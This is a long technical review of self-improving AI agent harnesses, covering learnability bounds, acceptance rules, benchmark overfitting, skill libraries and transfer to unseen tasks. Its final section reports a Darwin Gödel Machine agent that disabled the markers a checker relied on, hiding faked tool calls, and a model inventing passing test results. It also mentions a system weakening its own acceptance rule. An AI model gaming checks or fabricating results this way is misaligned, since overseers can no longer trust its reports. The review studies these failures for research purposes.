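The theorem is that the reachable family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" here means distribution-free PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable. For any error tolerance and confidence level, some fixed number of examples is enough to find, with that confidence, a predictor whose error is within that tolerance of the best in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from.

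If the VC dimension is finite, the limit above applies to the whole family at once. The predictor with the lowest measured error then has a true error at most two allowances above the best, and more examples make the allowance as small as desired. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough. For any sample size m, the family shatters some set of 2m points. Suppose all test cases come from that set and coin tosses decide their labels. A learner given m examples has no information about the labels of at least half the points and gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least 25%, even though the family contains a predictor that gets every point right.

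A cap has to cover every program the loop could reach, including those that combine changes to different parts. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a coding agent at any one moment is a single program, and a family with one member has a VC dimension of 0. The set of all programs the loop might write can still have an enormous dimension.

The theorem does not settle whether a real system would edit itself past the boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen if the system always has a capacity-increasing edit available and its utility includes a bonus for capacity. Few developers would reward capacity directly. A polynomial learner rewarded only for accuracy gains nothing from a higher degree once it fits all m of its training examples, which happens at degree m − 1 at the latest. But by then its family of polynomials may already be large enough to fit any labels,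 so leaving out the capacity bonus does not prevent overfitting.

### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two conditions, which they call Two-Gate. The candidate's error on a validation set, kept separate from the training data, must be lower than the incumbent's by at least

2ε + τ

where ε is the allowance for the whole permitted family and τ is a margin that the designer chooses. The candidate's predictors must also belong to that family, whose VC dimension cannot exceed a cap K(m) set according to the number of training examples.

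The factor of two is needed because the candidate's true error may be up to ε higher than its measured error, and the incumbent's may be up to ε lower. If the measured improvement is at least 2ε + τ, the true improvement is at least τ. With high probability, this holds for every accepted change in the run. The final predictor is also close to the best one in its class, and the gap shrinks as the training set grows. Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of changes. If τ is five percentage points, a system that starts with 50% error can accept at most ten changes.

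The loop can use the same validation set throughout, because ε covers every permitted predictor at once. The designer must fix the family, the cap and the margin before seeing the validation results. A designer who raises the cap after a disappointing run needs new data or a method designed for reusing validation data.

In practice, the rule may accept almost nothing. For the library with 500 tasks, it would require a lead of 23 points plus τ with 20 components, and 32 points plus τ with 200. The cap may therefore be the useful part of Two-Gate, and could be combined with a more sensitive test, such as a paired one.

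Both conditions also depend on the rule staying in force. If the system can edit its own acceptance rule, it may weaken the cap to let through changes that increase its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule immutable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the same cap. The last option needs something to enforce that requirement, and they do not claim to have solved this regress. Keeping the rule in read-only storage, as Shah and Kathrotia recommend for grading scripts, avoids the regress but prevents the system from improving the rule.

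### Why the number of parts is a poor measure

For large models, these formulas often give limits that are true but too loose to be useful. A neural network with 60 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 1.9 billion possible settings. With 50,000 test images, the formula for M gives an allowance of more than 11,000 percentage points, but two error rates can never differ by more than 100. Networks of this size still do well on new images. Wang and colleagues accept this and present the cap as a condition for worst-case guarantees. They don't claim that every large model will overfit.

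*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) counts the information someone would need to reproduce the training method, rather than the model's 60 million weights. This is more realistic because researchers use the test set to choose the method, and the weights then follow from the training data and a random starting point. A model that takes k bits to describe is one of at most 2ᵏ possibilities, which gives a gap of roughly √(k/N) on N test examples.

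The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything about the field up to the creation of the test set, and nothing after it. This referee understands "momentum 0.9", an old training technique, without further explanation. Batch normalization, a way of rescaling signals inside a network, appeared after the ImageNet test set and may have become popular partly because it raised scores on that benchmark. The description therefore has to explain it, which adds about 100 bits.

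By this method, the image classifier ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe. The lower figures apply if the referee knows AlexNet, an earlier classifier whose design may not have depended on the 2012 test set, and if English takes one bit per character. ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.49% on the 50,000 ImageNet images (an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses). Its true error rate is then at most 7.39% to 9.49%, depending on the description. The estimate is rough because someone has to decide what the referee knows and how to encode each instruction, but it is far more informative than counting weights.

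By the same reasoning, a long search tool adds few bits to an agent if any engineer would have installed it before seeing the tasks. A one-line rule about an oddly named folder may add more, because only the test results would have suggested it.

### Reused benchmarks held up better than expected

Machine-learning researchers have tested models on the same public benchmarks for years, often copying designs that scored well. At worst, this could have made the benchmarks meaningless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened by building new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took images from the original sources and followed the original selection procedures as closely as they could.

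All the classifiers did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking barely changed. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet to about 1.1. The newest models therefore widened their lead, whereas they should have lost most of it if years of tuning had mainly fitted the old test images.

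Recht and colleagues blame slightly harder images for most of the drop. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set, each requiring a different level of agreement among human annotators that an image showed its labelled object. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 points above it, even though all the images were correctly labelled. They could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. A ratio above one could also hide mild overfitting, since the best CIFAR-10 model scored 98.4% on the old set and had little room to improve there.

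Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It randomly splits each test set into a public part, which gives competitors a score after every submission, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Some received up to 35,000 submissions, but the two scores generally stayed close. Among the top tenth of submissions, they typically differed by less than one point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that the two scores tend to move together, though with considerable variation.

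The exceptions are important for self-improvement loops. Of 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had large gaps. In one, the public and private parts came from different distributions. The other four had very little test data, such as 90 public examples or recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, while the loops described earlier often use 40 to 200 tasks. Small datasets also cause trouble when researchers tune a model's settings automatically. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes earlier work in which performance often fell between validation and test, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer.

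### Passing a strategy through a short prompt

Recht and colleagues suggested that researchers might avoid overfitting because ordinary methods produce only a limited range of models. This explanation is hard to test on people because they cannot forget what they have seen. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested it on language-model agents, which start afresh each time.

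One agent, the explorer, repeatedly edited a training script and received a validation score for each model it trained, but could not see the validation examples. Whenever it set a new record, a second agent read its notes and code and summarised the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received only that summary, the training data and some starter code. It could not see validation scores or tune its model. All three were instances of Claude Opus. If the reproducer matched the explorer, everything it needed from the validation results must have fitted into the summary.

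Bertran and colleagues ran the experiment on eight datasets. They counted a strategy as reproduced if the explorer's result was no more than 5% better than the reproducer's, in relative terms.

| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene-Expr | Classifying synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
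| SST-2 | Classifying the sentiment of sentences | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Classifying images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-100 Diffusion | Removing noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Predicting which answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predicting text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

In total, the reproducers matched 38 of 41 records, and the counts were the same with 64-token summaries. The explorers' validation results also stayed close to their results on a separate holdout set, even after up to several hundred attempts. In one text-prediction run, the explorer made about 30 non-default choices. Its strategy still worked with a 16-token summary, but not with an eight-token one, which left out the batch size and two details of the network's design.

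With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can hold at most about 530 bits, close to the lower of Arora and Zhang's estimates for ResNet-152. The formal limit is still loose, allowing a gap of about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples, because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, including gibberish. Bertran and colleagues therefore treat the token count as a practical measure of length and rely mainly on the experiment.

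The 5% criterion is also easy to meet on some datasets. Reproducers given no strategy reached 91.1% on SST-2 and 79.2% on Folktables. In separate runs with less feedback, the explorers' final models scored 94.3% and 81.9%, so a blank summary would have passed on both. On Gene-Expr, the reproducers reached 61.8% and the explorers' models 74.9%, so a blank summary would clearly have failed. Bertran and colleagues report that the blank prompt did not come close on any dataset to the later results obtained with summaries.

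### Learning from one bit at a time

In those separate runs, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer after each attempt only whether the new model had beaten the best so far, an idea adapted from Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015). On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well on the holdout set as those that received exact scores, or slightly better. The exact scores apparently added little, probably because the useful choices made large enough differences to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

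One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own model, which the prompt experiment does not. The first model always counts as an improvement, so if the j-th improvement comes within T attempts, there are at most

C(T − 1, j − 1)

possible histories leading to it. REUSE counts histories in much the same way. With a limit of 50 attempts and seven improvements, the seventh model could come from about 14 million histories. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence for all seven together, its allowance is 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the first.

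For classification, Bertran and colleagues used a sharper formula that accounts for accuracy, since scores near 0% or 100% vary less. This gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, and some later models were better than earlier ones by more than the margins. This result depends on the size of the validation set. With 100 tasks instead of 5,000, the basic formula would give a margin of 33 points for the seventh improvement.

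### Deliberate overfitting

If compression explains why the ordinary runs did not overfit, an overfitted strategy should lose its advantage when it passes through a short prompt. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation result by any means. They made overfitting even easier on several datasets. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabelled 10% of the data.

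The explorers soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, in relative terms. In all 38 cases, reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer. They also failed at six of the other 64 records, so the check had no misses and a false-alarm rate of 9%.

This confirms the prediction for a rather crude form of overfitting. A model that has memorised hundreds of labels cannot pass them on in 128 tokens, and the reproducer had no validation examples to memorise itself. Its instructions also told it to ignore any advice to use them. The experiment doesn't show whether the check would catch a short rule that happens to help on a few test tasks. It also changed the instructions and the access to examples together, so it cannot separate their effects.

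The language model's training data is another complication. Arora and Zhang's referee must know nothing that researchers discovered after the test set appeared. Claude Opus was probably trained on years of published work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including which methods scored well on them. Bertran and colleagues argue against simple memorisation as an explanation, because the explorers improved gradually and very short summaries failed. But they made the validation and holdout sets by splitting the standard evaluation data, so any knowledge of what works on that data would help on both halves, and comparing the halves could not reveal it.

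### When a growing harness is safe

Description length explains harmless growth better than the number of parts does. Each additional bit of choice requires about 35 more test tasks to keep the allowance at ten points, or 139 to keep it at five. Bertran and colleagues suggest measuring those bits more precisely with a language model's probabilities, so that an expected instruction counts as fewer bits than a strange one of the same length.

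Suppose such a model gives a prompt rule a probability of one in a million. Encoding that rule takes about 20 bits, and keeping the allowance to ten points requires about 875 tasks. Fifty equally improbable rules would require about 35,000 tasks. A harness that adds a special case after every failure can quickly come to need more tasks than its evaluation set contains. Replacing ten special cases with a general method may make a harness less prone to overfitting as well as shorter.

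Short strategies and large validation sets together plausibly explain the good record of image benchmarks and of Bertran and colleagues' ordinary runs. Many self-improving agents work under less favourable conditions, with far fewer tasks and with proposers that often read the failed tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows its model the private tests of failed tasks, so in that respect it is closer to the explorers that could see the validation examples than to those that received only scores.

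A developer could still use the compression check by asking a fresh agent to rebuild a harness from a short description, without the logs. If the rebuilt version scores much lower, the original may depend on details of the test tasks, or it may contain a useful method that needs a longer explanation. A matching score doesn't rule out overfitting or cheating, because a dozen tokens are enough for a hint like "Look in the oddly named folder first" or an instruction to make the test script exit at once.

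## Whether gains from added patches and tools carry over to new tasks

Capacity theory gives a worst-case bound on how far a harness can overfit. A developer can measure the actual overfitting by freezing the harness and running it on tasks that the search never used. Several early studies of harness evolution skipped this step and reported final scores on the benchmark that had guided the edits. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* and also checked whether editing a harness achieves more than giving the agent several tries at each task.

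### Editing the harness or trying again

The main benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a command-line terminal, such as building software or recovering a damaged database. Every method started from the same simple harness, whose only tool ran shell commands, and had five attempts per task.

Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts. Sequential refinement shows the agent a summary of its last attempt before the next one. Harness evolution revises one shared harness after each round, based on the results for all tasks. Harness scaling gives each task its own copy of the harness and revises the copies separately. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three language models.

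| Method | Final answer, without tests to check it | Solved at least once, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

The best method in each column did not change the harness. Five attempts with successive versions of the shared harness solved fewer tasks than five attempts with the original.

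The right-hand column favours repetition in one respect, because a user can pick out the successful attempt only if tests exist for that task. A better harness should help on the first attempt, but the best evolved harness solved only 69.7% of tasks on a single attempt, about two points more than the original, even though the search had used those same tasks. When the budget was doubled to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, harness scaling scored slightly higher than sequential refinement (94.4% against 93.1%), though the gap could be due to chance. Harness evolution still came last of the four methods.

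*Learning from Research* (2026) helps explain why repeated attempts compare so well with an evolved harness. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, an evolved harness allowed a Qwen model to solve, in all three runs, 144 tasks that it had not solved consistently with the original harness. The model had already solved 132 of them in one or two of its three original runs. The new harness mainly made existing abilities more reliable, which is useful to someone who gets one attempt, but repeated attempts with the original harness would recover many of the same tasks.

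### Results on unseen tasks

To measure transfer, Wang, Zhu and colleagues split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final test. On those 34, the chosen harness scored 1.2 points above the original with Claude Opus 4.6, matched it with GPT-5.4 and scored 1.4 points below it with GPT-5.4 mini. The average score was 63.2% for both harnesses.

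They see a strong tendency to overfit in this result. However, harness evolution had gained only about two points when they tested it on its own search tasks, so there was little improvement to lose. The test is also coarse, because one task out of 34 is worth nearly three points. Ten tasks are also a weak basis for choosing a harness.

Many edits to the shared harness were sensible general advice, such as writing the required output early or copying fragile files before changing them. Others stored fixes for particular tasks, which a competent agent could often rediscover in a single attempt. Neither kind helped much with the hardest tasks, where the model lacked the knowledge or reasoning to solve them. The growing prompt also took up space.

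*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test, with 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and the other 450 kept unseen. AHE, the search method that Wang, Zhu and colleagues also used, gained 9.0 points on the 50 search tasks and 3.1 points on the unseen ones, so about a third of the gain carried over.

The researchers' own system, HarnessCompass, rejects edits that name a specific task, test or private function, and code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. With this ban alone, the harness gained 8.0 points on the search tasks and 6.8 on unseen tasks. When the researchers also let the agent report problems with the harness, the search score rose by another four points, or two tasks, but the unseen score fell by 2.6 points. The complete system, which also edits instructions and executable parts separately before merging them, scored 66.0%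 on the search tasks and 60.4% on unseen tasks, up from 54.0% and 51.6% for the original harness.

### Tools written for a single game

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found large gains from harness editing on long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human, and an agent that takes twice as many on a level gets a quarter of the credit.

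Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games with a fixed harness, 59.3 when the agent could edit its stored notes, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and skills. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups.

In one game, the player has to match small symbols, and GPT-5.6 Terra misread their size. When it could edit only its notes, it recorded long lists of failed combinations and completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that read the symbols pixel by pixel and another that recognised rotated and mirrored copies. With these tools, it completed all six levels in 256 actions.

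This experiment tests something different from the Terminal-Bench split, because the agent was scored on the same game it was playing when it edited its harness. A tool that fits only that game's symbols would be useless in other games, but it is useful here. In the notation of the first section, the range of tasks Q consists of a single game, so the aim is to fit that game closely. The result shows that agents can adapt better to an unfamiliar game if they can write tools, but not whether those tools would help in another game.

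The comparison also limits actions in the game but not computation, so a search program can examine thousands of possible moves without using any actions. On EdgeBench, a benchmark that includes programming bots for strategy and simulation games, both methods had 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. The gains there were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Those are the best scores each run reached, so a harmful edit could waste time but not lower the result.

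### One harness for five benchmarks

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Qiankai Xu tested a harness meant for many kinds of task. The search started from a 49-line program and ran for five rounds. Each round used 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, covering terminal work, simulated apps, document analysis, banking conversations and software repair. The same model solved the tasks and edited the harness. Xu then measured performance on separate tasks from the same benchmarks. The comparison harness in the last column is Codex for GPT models and Claude Code for GLM models.

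| Model | Original | Evolved | Change, with 95% interval | Harness written by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.8% |

The stronger model in each family therefore produced a harness about as good as one that engineers built. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol averages three separate searches, each gaining more than 4.5 points.

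Xu also tried the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five benchmarks that the search had not used. The average score rose from 58.5 to 70.9, and the interval for the gain was 8.6 to 16.3 points. Most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions over a large collection of web pages, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

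On BrowseComp-Plus, the original harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and a broad search could return millions of characters. On 65 of the 100 tasks, this exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. The evolved harness shortened long outputs, and the agent answered 57 of those 65 questions correctly. The patch carried over because the new tasks triggered the same fault. The Darwin Gödel Machine's better editing tools may have carried over between benchmarks for a similar reason.

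This may also explain why the two studies disagree about Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 18 points on unseen tasks there, while Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no average gain. Xu's original harness had no time limit on commands and no protection against long outputs, and almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. The harness used by Wang, Zhu and colleagues apparently already had a time limit. The models and the number of search tasks also differed, so this is only a partial explanation.

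### A patch that helps one task and breaks others

After the fifth round, Xu continued the GPT-5.6 Sol search for two rounds on a new benchmark. Each round also reran 20 tasks that the agent had solved earlier, to guard against losses. Four of the rerun tasks in the last round came from GAIA2, the benchmark of simulated apps. In one, the agent asked the user a question, got no answer and placed an order that it could not cancel.

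According to the messaging tool's description, a successful message ends the agent's turn, so the proposer made the harness end the task after any such message. This would have prevented the order, but some GAIA2 tasks require the agent to keep working after contacting the user. The table shows results on 100 unseen GAIA2 tasks, 20 of each type.

| Type of task | Examples the proposer saw in the last round | Solved before the two rounds | Solved after |
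|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out instructions | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Handling unclear requests | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Searching for information | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Adapting when the situation changes | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Acting at the right time | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The task types with examples in the rerun sample kept their total of 38 solved tasks, while the two types without examples fell from nine solved tasks to none. Rerunning old tasks protects only the types included in the sample.

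Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, give a formula for when such trade-offs pay. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent already solves. If an edit fixes a fraction r of the failures and breaks a fraction q of the successes, the change in the score is

(1 − p) × r − p × q

Suppose an edit fixes 20% of the tasks an agent fails and breaks 10% of the tasks it solves. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks gains five percentage points, but one that solves 80% loses four, because it has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break.

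The search method Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for the search but lowered the score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, from 73.2% to 69.0%. On DeepSWE, it fixed nearly half of the failed runs and broke less than a quarter of the successful ones. The score still fell because there were almost three times as many successes as failures. Some of the fixes and new failures were due to chance.

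TransHarness stores advice that tells the agent to check the current task's requirements, along with a condition for when to show that advice. It fixed about as many runs as Meta-Harness but broke far fewer. It scored 76.4%, a gain of 3.2 points over the original harness, with an interval from −2.4 to 8.8. When Xia and colleagues replaced the advice with fixed corrections, the score dropped to 65.5%, well below the original harness's 73.2%.

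Patches often do harm because the proposer states them too broadly. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, followed a skill that told an agent to create a summary file when a task required one. A later edit changed this to always creating one. The score rose by five points on training tasks and fell by five on test tasks. An earlier edit that added general checks, such as verifying the number of rows, had raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by ten.

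Across six benchmarks, Piao and colleagues found 21 skills that improved performance on their training tasks. On test tasks, five kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Part of this drop is the winner's curse, because the same training scores were used to identify the improved skills and to measure their gains.

The paper's method keeps only a guide to writing skills. For each task, the model uses the guide to write a new skill and then discards it, so a column name or file path from one task cannot affect another. The loop adopts a change to the guide only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks. This method beat the best existing one by 4.3 to 22.5 points, although it had an extra model call for each task and could retry once.

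### What happens as a skill library grows

Most systems keep the skills they learn in a library. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, traces these libraries back to early systems such as Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft and stored working programs for later use. An agent benefits from a stored skill only if it can find it, and Li concludes that searching an unstructured library can become less accurate as the library grows.

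*Skill++* (2026) examined 200 selection errors in a growing library. In most of them, a similar newer skill had replaced the required one, or generic and redundant skills had filled the available places. Rewriting each new skill's description to distinguish it from similar older ones prevented most of the loss, so the library could keep growing without older skills becoming hard to find.

Irrelevant skills can make a system perform worse. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the success rate of a system called LYRA fell from 93% to 66% when the prompt contained randomly chosen skills and examples instead of relevant ones. Experience from one kind of work can also mislead an agent in another. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), the memory method that worked best when an agent's tools changed had a pass rate of only 4.4% when the agent's skills changed instead, possibly because the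 method's notes emphasised using tools over following the skills.

An average can hide this kind of interference. One self-evolving agent in *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) scored 3.46 points higher on average than a frozen copy of itself, but 1.68 points lower than the copy when the tasks from one domain were excluded.

Skills also go out of date. *Always-On Agents* (2026) uses the term "skill shadowing" for when an agent reuses a procedure that worked before the environment or goal changed. Repairing such skills is difficult. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a benchmark in which agents had to update skills after new software releases. The best of six agents achieved an F1 score of 69.7%, which penalises both missed and mistaken updates.

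Some stored experience transfers well. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), skills written from failures on 16 customer-service tasks raised success by 9 to 17 points on 86 unseen tasks with new customers and orders. The agent used the skills on at least 78 of the 86. As with the shortened outputs on BrowseComp-Plus, the gain depended on the same failures recurring.

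### Pruning and merging

Voyager had no step for removing skills. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes simple rules for doing so. The system deletes a skill after five rounds without use and merges a new skill into an old one if their similarity score reaches 0.8. It can also promote a useful skill to a standing rule that appears in every prompt.

Deleting unused skills can remove one the agent needs later. A skill for repairing a corrupted database, for example, may go unused for five rounds and still be essential in the sixth. Promoting a skill so that it applies to every task saves the agent from having to find it, but also exposes every task to the skill's mistakes. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that deleting the least-used entries from a full library gradually replaced general skills with specialised ones for recent tasks. Merging related skills before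 adding new ones preserved more of the earlier abilities.

Conflicting rules need careful merging. A coding agent may have one lesson to fix a shared function and another to keep the fix local. Under the instructions for *HarnessCompass*, the proposer should replace such a pair with a test for choosing between them, which it could not find by comparing wording alone. If the function gives several callers a wrong value, the agent should fix the function, and if only one caller has a problem, it should leave the function alone.

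Repeated rewriting can also remove useful details. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote skills for 30 rounds without learning whether the changes helped. The pass rate fell from 39.9% to 26.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 52.9% to 40.2% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Restoring lost material that the models would probably not have supplied on their own recovered 10.4 and 7.9 points, respectively. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that small libraries of well-revised skills worked better than collections of isolated fragments, and that a wrong skill added early could keep hurting performance. Both results suggest testing deletions and rewrites as carefully as additions.

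### Overfitting, lack of room and weak models

A harness can get a disappointing score on new tasks for reasons other than overfitting. The remaining failures may have causes that changes to the harness can't fix, or the model may be unable to use what the search added. Run logs and scores on the search tasks can help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Search tasks | New tasks | Further evidence |
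|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Clear gain | Smaller gain, no gain or a loss | Rules depend on details of the search tasks |
| Little room to improve | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Repeated attempts and other good harnesses fail on the same tasks |
| Model cannot use the component | Little gain or a loss | Little gain or a loss | The agent ignores or misuses it, while a stronger model benefits |

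One of Xu's early experiments fits the first row. A search on GAIA2 that showed the proposer 12 results at a time raised the training score from 31.7% to 55.0%, but the score on unseen tasks rose only from 44% to 47%. The proposer had copied the text and answers of training tasks into the code. With 24 results at a time, the training score reached only 48.3%, but the score on unseen tasks reached 54%. Each setting had only one run, so the exact difference is uncertain. Testing on unseen tasks may also miss a shortcut that exploits the grader.

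The flat result on Terminal-Bench fits the second row better, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may come from the models. But a better harness could still have added many points through greater reliability alone, because five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 67.6% for a single attempt.

In *DarwinX* (2026), an evolved harness solved 28 of 41 unseen tasks, three more than the original. That lead is inconclusive, because a sign test would give p = 0.125 even if the evolved harness also solved every task the original did.

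A model can misuse a reasonable component, as GLM-5.3 did. Its evolved harness gave it direct access to the GAIA2 tools, but the tool descriptions did not specify data types. The model often wrote numbers as text, which made its commands fail. The original harness avoided this problem by making the model write the requests itself on the command line.

GPT-5.6 Luna had trouble writing components. Its harness deleted old messages to save space, including the user's request in 89 of 100 GAIA2 runs. This made runs longer, which the proposer treated as pointless repetition, so it shortened the stored history further. The same model scored 54.8% with Codex, compared with 46.5% with the original harness, so it could use a good harness even though it had failed to write one. Xu's loop adopted any version that ran without errors and never compared its score with the current version's. Even a simple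 comparison on a varied set of tasks could have caught a loss of nine points.

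## Exploiting the evaluator

A loop can compare scores carefully and still choose badly if the scores are false. This happened when Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the goal of stopping its own language model from faking tool use, instead of its usual goal of solving more software tasks.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of running the tool. One log contains passing results for six tests that never ran. Sakana AI explains that such text became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

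The researchers measured the fault with markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point per task for a log without imitations. Once it had managed that, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

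The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, and had partly solved the problem. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool calls and tried deleting invented calls from the model's text. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, the second modification replaced them with a different kind of record. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

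Sakana AI credits the archive for the discovery because it lets researchers trace every change an agent has inherited. The researchers could read the modification and see that the fault remained.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agent, and report that gaming was more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding the code didn't prevent gaming, because the checker relied on markers produced by code the agent could edit. Running 3,000 tasks instead of three would have confirmed the false result. The edit also looks like routine tidying, with a comment about moving to a structured format. It is unclear whether the model was trying to defeat the checker, but the loop would have rewarded the edit either way.

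### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy (a measure that stands in for the real goal) can fail once people select for it.

In the regressional variant, a high score partly reflects luck. This is the winner's curse from the section on repeated testing. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary systems fails for unusual ones. For example, the faster of two working agents may well be better, but an agent that gives up immediately is faster than both without completing the task.

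The causal variant arises when someone changes the proxy without changing what it normally reflects. For example, careful agents may write more tests, but telling a careless agent to write more tests won't necessarily make it careful. In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal deliberately exploits the proxy.

Agent 114 fits the causal variant well, because markers in the model's text indicated invented tool calls, but removing the markers did not stop the model from inventing them. The case would also fit the adversarial variant if the model had intended to fool the checker. A larger evaluation set corrects only the regressional variant.

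### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe to optimise without being a perfect copy of the goal. They call a proxy hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Write J for true expected reward, J′ for expected proxy reward, and π₁ and π₂ for two policies, or ways of behaving. The proxy is hackable if there is a pair with

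J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) and J(π₂) < J(π₁)

Suppose a coding agent can fix the bug in each task, fake a pass, or give up. The true reward is 1 for a fix and 0 otherwise, while the evaluator's score is 1 for either a fix or a fake. An agent that fixes half of its tasks and gives up on the rest gets 50% on both measures. If it changes to 40% fixes and 30% fakes, its evaluator score rises to 70% and its true performance falls to 40%.

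Even if the evaluator catches 90% of the fakes, an agent that fixes 49% of tasks and fakes the other 51% scores about 54%, so the proxy is still hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if agents can mix behaviours freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because each expected reward is a weighted average over behaviours. If the weights really differ, some shift in behaviour raises one average and lowers the other.

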